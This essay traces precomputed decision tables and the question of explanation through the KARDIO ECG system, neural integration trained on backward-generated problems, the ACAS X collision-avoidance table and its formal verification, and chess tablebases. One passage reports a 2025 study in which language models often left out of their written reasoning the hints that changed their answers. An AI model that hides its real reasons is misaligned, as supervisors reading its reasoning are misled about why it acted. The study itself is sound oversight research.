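| 1 | 26 | 16 |
| 2 | 253 | 85 |
| 3 | 1,771 | 231 |
| 4 | 8,855 | 163 |
| 5 | 33,649 | 73 |
| 6 | 100,947 | 20 |

The model allows 588 of these 145,501 combinations, or 0.4 percent, and none of the 588 has seven arrhythmias. Ten of the simple arrhythmias, such as blocks, occur only with others. Computing the traces for all 588 combinations took 340 seconds.

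To make a diagnosis, the program compares a patient's trace with the stored ones and eliminates every combination that doesn't match. Usually a few remain, and the program ranks them using other clinical information. Like the engineer investigating a bridge, a doctor needs all the possible causes. *Diagnostic Efficiency of Deep and Surface Knowledge in KARDIO* (Mozetič, 1990) gives an example in which a trace fits a fast rhythm from the upper chambers with occasional extra beats, either with or without LGL syndrome. The diagnosis with the syndrome is potentially more dangerous and may need different treatment.

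### The second version

Three cardiologists tested the first table on 36 cases from their practice and compared its diagnoses with their own. Lavrač, Bratko and colleagues report in *KARDIO-E* (1985) that the test exposed several deficiencies. The builders then corrected the model, changed the language for describing traces and added five simple arrhythmias. The new table had 2,419 combinations and 140,966 trace descriptions, an average of 58 per combination.

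| Version | Simple arrhythmias | Allowed combinations | Trace descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, as reported in 1983 | 26 | 588 | Not reported |
| First, as reported in 1985 | 25 | 587 | Not reported |
| Second | 30 | 2,419 | 140,966 |

Two cardiologists estimated that the second table could identify about 95 percent of the rhythm disturbances found in routine examinations of the general population, and 75 percent of those in patients already referred to a cardiologist. They judged the system equal to a specialist in internal medicine who was highly skilled at reading ECGs but not a cardiologist. These figures are estimates, not counts of correct diagnoses, and the working program still used the first table when Lavrač and colleagues published them. They recommended the system for screening and teaching, and left the final diagnosis to a cardiologist.

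KARDIO also depends on a user to describe the trace by picking each feature from a menu. The user can answer "unknown", which eliminates nothing. Fromont, Hernandez and colleagues (2003), in *Kardio and Calicot*, examined what would happen if a computer supplied the descriptions. They took KARDIO's rules for three rhythms and kept only the detail that signal-processing programs of the time could extract. On real recordings, the rules indicated a block in the left branch of the heart's conduction system 3,438 times, and 1,432 of those were wrong. With the coarser descriptions, the rules could no longer distinguish a block on the left from one on the right.

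### Compressing the table

The second table took up more than five megabytes as a text file, a lot for a 1980s computer. The builders therefore compressed it by rule induction, using a different program from the ID3 that Shapiro used for chess. They made one set of rules for each of the ten features of a trace. Under one of these rules, a normal QRS complex implies that both branches conduct normally, the generator in the lower chambers is quiet, and a condition called WPW syndrome is absent.

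To diagnose a patient, the program finds the combinations that satisfy the rules for all ten features. The rules are broader than the original entries and allow some impossible combinations, so the program then removes these using the model's constraints. With this last step, the rules give the same diagnoses as the table.

Mozetič measured the savings on a smaller version with 943 combinations and 5,240 entries, which compression reduced from 750 kilobytes to 25. *Improving Diagnostic Efficiency in KARDIO* (Mozetič and Pfahringer, 1992) repeated the comparison with new software and added another way of running the model.

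| Method | Size in kilobytes | Average time for one trace, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 850 | 12 |
| Compressed rules | 20 | 77 |
| Model, trying combinations in turn | 20 | 1,060 |
| Model, narrowing down the possibilities | 40 | 96 |
| Model at four levels of detail | 50 | 98 |

Running the model forwards takes 3.8 milliseconds for each combination, so simulating all 943 takes under four seconds. The table saves that much time within four diagnoses. Reasoning backwards is slow mainly because impulses add together. Many different pairs of impulses could have produced the same sum, and the program may detect only much later that a pair conflicts with the rest of the trace.

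The fourth method in the table avoids most of this waste by keeping a list of all the values that are still possible and shortening it with each new fact. For example, an abnormal P wave leaves five possibilities for the impulse in the upper chambers. The program carries all five forward together instead of guessing one and starting again if it fails. A better search had made the hard direction about eleven times faster, and a doctor would hardly notice the difference between 96 milliseconds and 12, so by 1992 speed was no longer much of a reason to build this precomputed table.

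### Why doctors could get an explanation

If a doctor asks why KARDIO suggests a diagnosis, the program looks up the state of each part of the heart, runs the model forwards from there and shows the steps. In the example with LGL syndrome, the steps would show that a generator in the upper chambers fires too fast and that its impulses reach the lower chambers sooner than usual, which shortens the gap between the P wave and the QRS complex. If the doctor expected another diagnosis and asks why it is missing, the program lists the features that ruled it out or the constraints that make it impossible.

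A chess entry can be traced back to the rules of the game only through a long chain of other positions. KARDIO needs far fewer steps because its builders ordered its 62 rules so that none depends on a later one, so a single pass through them is enough. The intermediate results are conditions doctors already have names for, such as a blocked path or a silent generator. An inverted table is therefore easy to explain if the model behind it reaches each answer in a few steps that users recognise.

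The version of the model with four levels of detail makes explanations easier still, because a doctor can stop at whichever level answers the question. The top level has one generator and distinguishes only slow, normal and fast rhythms. The next level shows roughly where a fast rhythm starts, and the lower levels add the remaining faults.

Compression makes the program's answers harder to explain. Mozetič found that some compressed rules had a clear medical meaning but many were too complex to understand easily. Keravnou (1991), in *Book reviews*, points out that the model is only an intermediate step, since the program doesn't use it when diagnosing patients with the compressed rules. Without the model, the program would still be fast, but its explanations would be much poorer.

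A clear explanation from the model can also be wrong, because KARDIO's rules, unlike the rules of chess, describe what its builders and their medical advisers believed about the heart. On the *KARDIO* page, which offers the programs to other researchers, Mozetič (1992) warns that expert cardiologists did not all agree that the model was correct. A consistency check between the table and the model could not show whether the model was right about a patient.

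Pearce (1988), in *The Induction of Fault Diagnosis Systems from Qualitative Models*, makes the same point about machines. Pearce simulated the failure of every component in a model of a satellite's power supply and induced diagnostic rules from the results. The rules diagnosed every failure in the model correctly, so Pearce only had to validate that the model behaved like the real power supply. That is less work than checking each rule, because a correction to the model carries through to all the rules when the program regenerates them.

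### Making solved problems for a network

KARDIO's table covers every case in its model. In mathematics, there are usually too many cases to list, but a programmer can compute millions of them in the easy direction and train a neural network on the results.

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) did this for integration. Differentiation takes a function and gives its rate of change, and integration reverses this. Differentiation follows a few fixed rules and always works, but integration may need clever substitutions, and some functions have no integral that can be written as an ordinary mathematical expression. A full description of the standard general procedure for integration, the Risch algorithm, takes more than 100 pages.

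Lample and Charton's program generates a random function, differentiates it, and stores the derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer. If it generates x sin x, for example, the stored problem is to integrate sin x + x cos x, and the answer is x sin x. The expressions have up to 15 operations, and their counting method gives more than 10^33 of them. The program made 40 million examples this way, and the network had to learn from these to answer the rest.

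On 500 new problems made by the same method, the network's first answer was right 98.4 percent of the time. Mathematica, a leading commercial program, solved 84 percent with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, and Matlab and Maple solved 65.2 and 67.4 percent. These were the 2019 versions.

Lample and Charton made differential equations, which relate a function to its rate of change, in a similar way, by starting from a solution. For example, the program generates y = x log(c/x), where c can be any constant, and rearranges it to get c = x e^(y/x). Differentiating this removes the constant, and simplifying gives the equation xy′ − y + x = 0. The network then has to recover the solution from the equation.

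### Problems that differ from the ones people meet

Choosing answers at random doesn't give a random selection of questions. Suppose a teacher makes exercises on square roots by picking whole numbers from 1 to 31 and squaring them. Sixteen of the 31 possible exercises use numbers up to 256, though these numbers cover only about a quarter of the range up to 961. None of the 31 uses 500. This doesn't matter if students look up answers in a complete list of squares, but it does if they have to learn a method from the exercises.

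In Lample and Charton's data, differentiation usually made expressions longer, so the backward method produced long problems with short answers. For comparison, they also generated random functions and had a program called SymPy integrate them. This forward method produced short problems with long answers. The integral of x³ sin x has 15 operations, so the backward method would almost never generate it by chance. However, the forward method left out everything that SymPy couldn't solve.

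They reduced the bias with a third method, based on integration by parts. For two functions F and G with derivatives f and g, the integral of Fg equals FG minus the integral of fG. Let F be x and G be sin x. If the program has already stored −cos x as the integral of sin x, it can work out that the integral of x cos x is x sin x + cos x. Each known integral can help the program find others without an outside integration program.

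The next table shows how often networks trained on different data found a correct answer among 50 attempts.

| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | Problems made by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 percent | 17.2 percent | 88.9 percent |
| Backward | 27.5 percent | 99.7 percent | 59.2 percent |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 percent | 99.7 percent | 99.5 percent |
| All three | 94.3 percent | 99.7 percent | 99.7 percent |

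The network trained only on backward problems had learned that integrals tend to be shorter than the functions they come from, and it failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin x. Its near-perfect score on backward problems is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on textbook problems. The comparison with Mathematica also favours the network, because the test problems came from the backward method. Forward problems would have favoured Mathematica, since they include only functions that an existing program can integrate.

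### Checking the answers

A user can easily check the network's integral by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function. Checking that a chess position is won in 31 moves takes far more work, unless the user already trusts the table's other entries.

Because checking an answer takes little computation, the network can also make several attempts. For the harder of the two kinds of differential equation that Lample and Charton tried, its first answer was right only 43 percent of the time, but at least one of its first 50 answers was right for 81.2 percent of the problems. The check also accepts correct answers that differ from the stored one. But it doesn't help when the network finds no correct answer, and the network trained on backward problems still found none for 72.5 percent of the forward ones.

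Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, applied the backward method to the problem of finding functions that prove a system is stable. A system such as a set of orbiting planets is stable if it stays close to its resting state or regular motion after a small disturbance. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov proved that a system is stable if there is a function whose value is lowest at the resting state and never increases as the system moves. His theorem gives no way to find the function, and 130 years later mathematicians had systematic methods for only a few special cases.

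Working backwards, a programmer can choose the height first and then build a system in which the height never increases, instead of starting with the system and having to guess the height. Let the height be V = x² + y². Moving in the direction (−x, −y) goes straight downhill, and moving in the direction (y, −x) stays level. Adding the two gives a system in which x changes at the rate y − x and y changes at the rate −x − y. The height changes at the rate 2x(y − x) + 2y(−x − y) = −2x² − 2y², which is never positive, so the system is stable.

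The trained network found Lyapunov functions for stable systems. A stable system can have infinitely many, so an answer has to be checked against the definition, not just compared with the stored one. This requires showing that an expression is never positive, which is harder than showing that two expressions are equal, as in checking an integral. A successful check proves that the system is stable, however the network found the function.

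### When a language model writes the question

Researchers have also used the backward method to train language models on problems stated in words. *MathGenie* (2024) starts from 15,000 mathematics problems with human-written solutions. One model alters the solutions, and another writes a new question to fit each altered solution. This reversal is less reliable than differentiation, because a model can write a question that doesn't match the solution.

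*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) adds a check for this. Dynamic programming solves a problem in stages and reuses the results, as in Bellman's analysis of chess endings. The researchers start with a program they have good reason to think is correct, and a language model writes a problem for it. A model then solves the problem from its description, and the researchers keep the example if the answer matches the original program's output.

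Throwing out every mismatch would introduce another bias, since the problems models get wrong are often difficult. After a mismatch, the model therefore reviews and revises its reasoning before writing a new solution. This keeps more difficult problems in the training data.

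## Deciding when an unexplained table may be trusted

A wrong integral from a network does little harm, because the user can check it by differentiating before relying on it. Michie and Johnston worried about tables whose answers people have to act on without such a check, in settings where a mistake could kill.

### Michie and Johnston's argument

Michie and Johnston imagine a table like Thompson's that runs a factory, a transport network or a defence system. Each row pairs a situation with an action. Two supervisors are on duty to take over if the system breaks down. One day it does something as odd as moving the rook away from its king, and they can't tell whether it has failed or found something they missed. If they ask, they get the same entry again. From this, Michie and Johnston argue as follows:

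1. A table gives an action without reasons.
2. The people in charge have to tell a malfunction from a correct but strange action.
3. To do so, they need reasons in concepts they already use.
4. A program that can give such reasons will perform less well than one built only for performance.
5. In air traffic control, air defence and nuclear power, that loss is worth accepting.

In one of their examples, flights on the East Coast of the United States are re-routed to Dallas for no apparent reason. In another, a warning system reports twenty Russian missiles, and the officer in charge must be able to ask why before pressing the button. They want decisions to be "not only scrutable but refutable". They consider the loss of performance acceptable because machines, unlike people, keep getting cheaper. They also suggest that society might one day refuse to certify systems that nobody can understand,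 as it refuses to certify unsafe cars.

They ask for explanations only when a problem is so hard that people and machines have to solve it together, or when lives or the economy depend on the answer. But if a program schedules jobs better than a human project director, the director has little reason to look inside it. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, likewise allows that a program that makes good decisions without explaining them may be a very valuable product, though he declines to call it an expert system.

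### Where the argument is open to attack

A system can explain its answers even if its table contains no reasons. KARDIO's table contained only traces and faults, but the program could go back to the model of the heart and show the steps behind a row. The claim that a table gives no reasons therefore applies fully only when users cannot understand those steps, as in chess.

Supervisors can also detect many malfunctions without an explanation of the system's answers. A consistency check can establish in advance that a chess table is right, and a checksum can show that the file is undamaged, so a strange move is no cause for alarm. Neither test detects false data from a sensor, which is the most likely fault in the missile example, but in that case the officer mainly needs other evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav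 Petrov, judged the alarm false because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov later admitted that he had been far from certain, so his success is a weak argument for leaving officers without explanations.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that tested reliability can matter more than an explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. They rely on these drugs because of evidence that they work. London also argues that a plausible explanation can mislead. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors to suppress extra heartbeats, which were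 known to predict sudden death. When researchers ran a trial, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

But a test can miss a fault that a reader would notice. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a program that learned readable rules from hospital records. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A program that followed the rule and sent them home would have scored well on the old records but killed people. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers chose not to use it because it might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. London could reply that the proper test is a trial of the program in use, but such a trial would expose the fault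 by harming patients.

An explanation is useful only if it gives the real reasons. Michie and Johnston warned that adding a friendly interface to an incomprehensible program is like giving telescopes to people in Dover who want to see the Eiffel Tower, which is hidden by the curve of the earth. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that language models that write out their reasoning often leave out the real reasons. The researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent, so a supervisor who relied on the written reasoning would usually have been checking the wrong reasons.

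The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable programs don't have to perform worse than opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS can take in more than 130 facts about a person, but three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well. Rudin adds that a separate explanation can't match an opaque program in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the program.

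Michie's own evidence supports Rudin. He reports an experiment from the 1970s in which a program induced rules for 19 soybean diseases from 307 diagnosed plants. On 376 new plants, the rules of the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen were right 83 percent of the time, or 93 percent after he worked hard to improve them. The induced rules misdiagnosed one plant, and Jacobsen adopted them in place of his own.

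In Rudin's cases, as with the soybeans, experts had already chosen meaningful measurements. In chess, readable rules matched the table where players could supply suitable concepts. They couldn't do so for queen against two bishops, and nobody has readable rules for that ending. Whether a program that gives reasons must perform worse therefore depends on the problem, and someone has to try writing the readable version to find out.

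Giving up performance for transparency isn't always safer. If an opaque system prevents more deaths than a readable one, choosing the readable one means more people die. Michie and Johnston mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that gave no explanations. Doctors used it only under pressure from above, despite its "potentially life-saving power". Michie and Johnston treat this as a fault in the program, but patients would also have suffered if the doctors had refused to use it. More information isn't always safer either. According to their book, the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made more mistakes because alarms, meter readings and printouts overwhelmed them.

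### A table that helps aircraft avoid each other

Aviation now has a table of the kind Michie and Johnston feared. Large airliners must carry a collision-avoidance system, which tells the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. The standard system, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its planned successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table.

The old rules, used in TCAS, were also hard to understand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes many rules of thumb and parameter settings that compensate for sensor errors and slow pilots. TCAS also assumes that aircraft fly straight and that pilots respond in a fixed way, which makes it fragile. In 2002, TCAS told one airliner's crew to climb and another's to descend, but the first crew descended on a controller's instructions,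 and the two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the second crew, but its rules did not allow for that. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) adds that the rules are difficult to modify.

A program builds the new table by working back from the moment of a possible collision, as in retrograde analysis. It uses a model that gives the probability of each movement, rather than assuming an opponent who picks the worst reply. Every outcome has a penalty, which is large for a near collision and small for disturbing the pilots. The program computes and stores the average penalty for each piece of advice.

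In a toy version, heights come in steps, and the aircraft collide if they are at the same height when the time runs out. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for each second of advice. Without advice, the height difference stays the same 60 percent of the time, goes up one step 20 percent of the time and goes down one step 20 percent of the time. If the system advises a climb, the aircraft rises one step 80 percent of the time and otherwise stays where it is, because the pilot may be slow.

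| Seconds left | Same height, no advice | Same height, climb | One step above, no advice | One step above, climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 210 | 200 | 10 |
| 2 | 130 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| 3 | 40.8 | 31.6 | 19.6 | 14 |
| 4 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 15.7 |

For example, when the aircraft are at the same height with two seconds left, the penalty for a climb is 60, which is 10 for the advice plus 80 percent of 10 and 20 percent of 210 from the row above. The best advice is to climb when three seconds or fewer are left, but to wait when there are four, because the aircraft may drift apart on their own.

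In 2012, the real table needed up to 10 million states. Computing it took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer, and the table filled 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft every second, looks up the costs and picks the advice with the lowest cost. It interpolates between rows, which isn't possible with chess tables.

Some of the advice looked wrong at first. In a simplified version, the system delays its alert when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. It sometimes tells the lower aircraft, if it is already climbing, to keep climbing through the other's path. Engineers could explain both after plotting a slice of the table, though a pilot in flight has no such plot. The delay avoids alerts that turn out to be unnecessary or wrong, and the climb makes sense when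 there is no time left to level off and pass below. The engineers could find these reasons because they were familiar with the penalties and the model of movement, so the table is easier for its designers to understand than Thompson's is for chess players.

### Simulating the table and adjusting it for pilots

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested the table on more than 100,000 real encounters from radar records, artificial encounters generated by a statistical model, procedures such as parallel landings, and unlikely but difficult cases. Experts reviewed the results after each of six rounds and chose what to change.

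Many of the changes were for the pilots' benefit. Advice that reverses itself, or sends an aircraft through another's altitude, can confuse pilots or make them distrust the system, so the designers tried to make it rare. They also preferred advice that matched what a crew already meant to do. In one simulated encounter, TCAS told the crew to descend through the other aircraft's altitude and then to climb. ACAS X only told them not to descend, which they probably weren't planning to do. The designers made these trade-offs to get behaviour that people could accept, whereas Michie and Johnston wanted designers to make trade-offs so that a system could give reasons for its answers.

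In the 2012 simulations, the risk of a near collision was 4.8 percent of the risk without any system, compared with 9.0 percent for TCAS. The next table shows the number of alerts in three situations that are normally safe.

| Situation | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart in height | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart in height | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

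ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because its model of flight did not include them, a gap that no consistency check could have revealed.

### Comparing the table with the laws of motion

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, looked for faults in the table without relying on its own model. They used equations of motion to work out where the other aircraft could be without coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically if the pilot followed a given piece of advice. They proved these safe regions correct with a theorem prover, then compared them with a later version of the table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points.

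Under the assumption that pilots react after three seconds, 97.7 percent of the points were either safe or such that no advice could have made them safe. At the other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion points, different advice would have been safe.

A second comparison assumed that pilots react at once, and the share was similar, at 2.4 percent. In one case, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and will meet in about 22 seconds. The first is climbing at 50 feet a second. The other is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft pass each other's altitude and end up about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advice to the first aircraft is "do not climb". It levels off after rising about 155 feet, the other comes down 1,111 feet, and they pass only 67 feet apart. The main cause was a poor estimate of the time to the encounter, which the developers began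 to correct.

Not all the points that the two comparisons flagged are real dangers. The analysis assumes that both aircraft fly straight and that the pilot keeps following the first advice, while ACAS X can change its advice a second later. It also leaves out last-minute adjustments for the ground and for other aircraft with the system. The analysis could also miss dangers, because it covers only the grid points, and interpolation between them can produce advice that is not the best choice at any surrounding point.

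Jeannin and colleagues suggest also using the safe regions in flight, so that the system replaces any advice that falls outside them if a safe alternative exists. A short, proven rule would then check the advice from a table too large for anyone to read through, and engineers would have to understand only the rule.

Checks continued after the table for ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, became part of a published standard. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* (2019) revised requirements and tests after the first implementations exposed problems.

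EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) then compared a revised version of ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa was 16 to 24 percent safer when pilots followed the advice and about 47 percent safer when one of them didn't. It also gave about 60 percent fewer instructions to manoeuvre. TCAS did better when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, though both systems were very effective there.

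ACAS Xa gave instructions in only 85 percent of very close encounters, compared with 97 percent for TCAS. The encounters where it gave none involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety. But a pilot who sees another aircraft close by and hears nothing may well think the system has failed, which is the same problem the supervisors face in Michie and Johnston's story. EUROCONTROL recommends telling pilots during training that this will happen. It also recommends monitoring the system in service. Two recent faults in TCAS equipment had got past careful validation and taken more than a year to find and fix.

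### A network in place of the table

The tables for this family of systems can become very large, because each extra measurement multiplies the number of rows. *Policy compression for aircraft collision avoidance systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of shrinking them. One merges nearly identical parts of the table. The other trains a neural network to reproduce the stored costs, which cuts the storage by a factor of about 1,000. In simulations, the network did about as well as the table.

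A network is harder to check than a table because it gives an answer for every possible combination of measurements, so a program can't go through the answers row by row. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote a solver for this problem, *Reluplex*, and applied it to 45 small networks for the unmanned version of the system. It proved, for instance, that many of them always raise an alert when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. It also found inputs for which other desired properties failed. Such proofs cover only the properties that someone has specified.

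### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

Regulators have accepted ACAS Xa but do not require it. According to Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American equipment standard took effect in February 2020. By September 2023 no manufacturer had applied for approval under the standard, although the FAA had stopped taking new applications for TCAS in March 2022.

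European law still required TCAS at that time. *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023), from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed allowing ACAS Xa as well, and the EU changed its regulation in 2025. FlightGlobal calls this the first major change to the European rules since 2015. Pilots will see a familiar display, and airlines can keep their current equipment. According to EASA, ACAS Xa is the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS for European operations.

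TCAS remains the usual equipment. *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* (Morast, 2026) describes how it prevented a collision between two airliners over Atlanta in the summer of 2026. The article also shows why explanations would be hard to use in the cockpit. International standards give pilots five seconds to respond, or half that if the advice reverses. Startled crews may look out of the window, check their displays or wait for a controller, and a study that Morast cites found that nearly half respond weakly or incorrectly.

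Morast therefore wants pilots to have a better picture of nearby traffic before any alarm sounds. The article mentions "our trials" of the equipment that would provide it, so the recommendation is not neutral. The reasoning is still sound, because a crew that already knows where the other aircraft is needs less persuading and doesn't have to read an explanation in five seconds.

Michie and Johnston's argument is stronger when there is more time. Controllers who find flights re-routed to Dallas have minutes or hours to ask why, and may have information that the system lacks. In a cockpit, explanations are useful beforehand, when engineers and regulators examine the table, and afterwards, when investigators study what went wrong. Pilots do need to know whether the system is working. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil after the jet's crew failed to notice that its transponder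 and TCAS were off. Maggard describes how such accidents led the FAA to pay more attention to failures that give the crew no warning.

### How chess organisations treat their tables

The chess authorities had an easier decision, because their tables are exact and a wrong answer would lose a player only half a point or a point. They still had to decide whether players should benefit from wins that could be found only with a table.

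The fifty-move rule is meant to stop a player from dragging out a game that can't be won, but tables showed that it also cut short some winnable games. In the 1980s the international chess federation, FIDE, extended the limit for certain endings, and by the end of the decade it had set the limit at 75 moves for a short list of them. The list included queen against two bishops and two bishops against a knight, and the longest wins in both fit within that limit.

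FIDE dropped the exceptions in 1992 and went back to fifty moves for every ending. The year before, Lewis Stiller had used a computer to find six-piece wins that take more than 200 moves, so any list of exceptions would have needed constant revision. Defenders would also have had to sit through very long endings against opponents who mostly couldn't win them. Nobody doubted the tables, but FIDE decided that a game between people should not depend on wins that people can't find.

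Correspondence chess, by contrast, lets players claim results from tables. They have days for each move and may use computers, so making them play out a known result would test nothing. The International Correspondence Chess Federation began accepting claims from six-piece tables in 2013 and now accepts them from seven-piece tables. It does not apply the fifty-move rule to these claims, so a player can claim a win in a position that would be only a draw over the board, without understanding any of the winning moves.

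### A procedure for deciding

Five questions cover most of what separates these cases.

1. Are the rules exact? If they are, as in chess, a correct table settles the question it was built to answer. If the builder had to estimate them, as with pilots and aircraft, the table needs tests against real events as well.
2. Can someone check the entries without relying on the builder's code or model? If nobody can check the whole table, a simpler rule that limits its answers may be easier to prove.
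3. Can a person intervene in time? If so, that person needs evidence from another source, and reasons where they would help to expose a mistake. If not, the scrutiny has to come before use, and the system has to make its own failures obvious.
4. Who bears an error? A chess player who relies on a table risks a game. Passengers and patients haven't chosen the table and can't inspect it, so someone other than the builder should judge the evidence.
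5. Is an explicable strategy nearly as good? If it is, use it, since people can correct it, learn from it and notice when it no longer fits.

A readable program can make more mistakes than a table and still be safer if people catch enough of them. Suppose a table makes 1 harmful mistake in every 10,000 decisions and a readable program makes 2. If supervisors catch 60 percent of the readable program's mistakes and none of the table's, the readable program is safer, with 0.8 uncaught mistakes to the table's 1. If they catch only 20 percent, 1.6 remain and the table is safer. In general, if supervisors catch none of the table's mistakes, the readable program is safer when r(1 − c) < t, where r and t are the harmful mistakes made by the readable program and the table over the same number of decisions, and c is the share of the readable program's mistakes that supervisors catch.

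When there is no time to intervene, c is close to zero, and the system that makes fewer mistakes is the better choice. The calculation must also include good decisions that supervisors wrongly overrule. In Toronto, two masters who knew the rule about keeping king and rook together would have repeatedly and wrongly overruled the table.

| Question | Seven-piece chess tables | KARDIO | ACAS Xa | A system that re-routes flights |
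|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules? | Yes | No, experts disagreed about the model | No, they include estimates of pilots and aircraft | No |
| Independent check? | Yes, by rebuilding the table | Comparison with patients | Simulation, and proofs for simple encounters | Simulation |
| Time to intervene? | Yes | Usually | A few seconds | Minutes or hours |
| Who bears an error? | The player | The patient | Passengers and crew | Passengers and crew |
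| Explicable alternative? | Only for some endings | The model explains the answers | TCAS has rules, but complex ones and more risk | Worth trying to build |

Players can trust the chess tables' results without explanation, though a player who wants to learn an ending needs more than the tables. A doctor can use KARDIO's diagnoses as suggestions and read the explanation before acting on them. For ACAS Xa, the evidence favours using the table instead of the older rules, provided that regulators monitor it in service and correct or withdraw it if the results fall short of the simulations. Only the re-routing system should have to give its reasons, because controllers have time to use them and may know about a closed runway or a storm that the table's builders left out.
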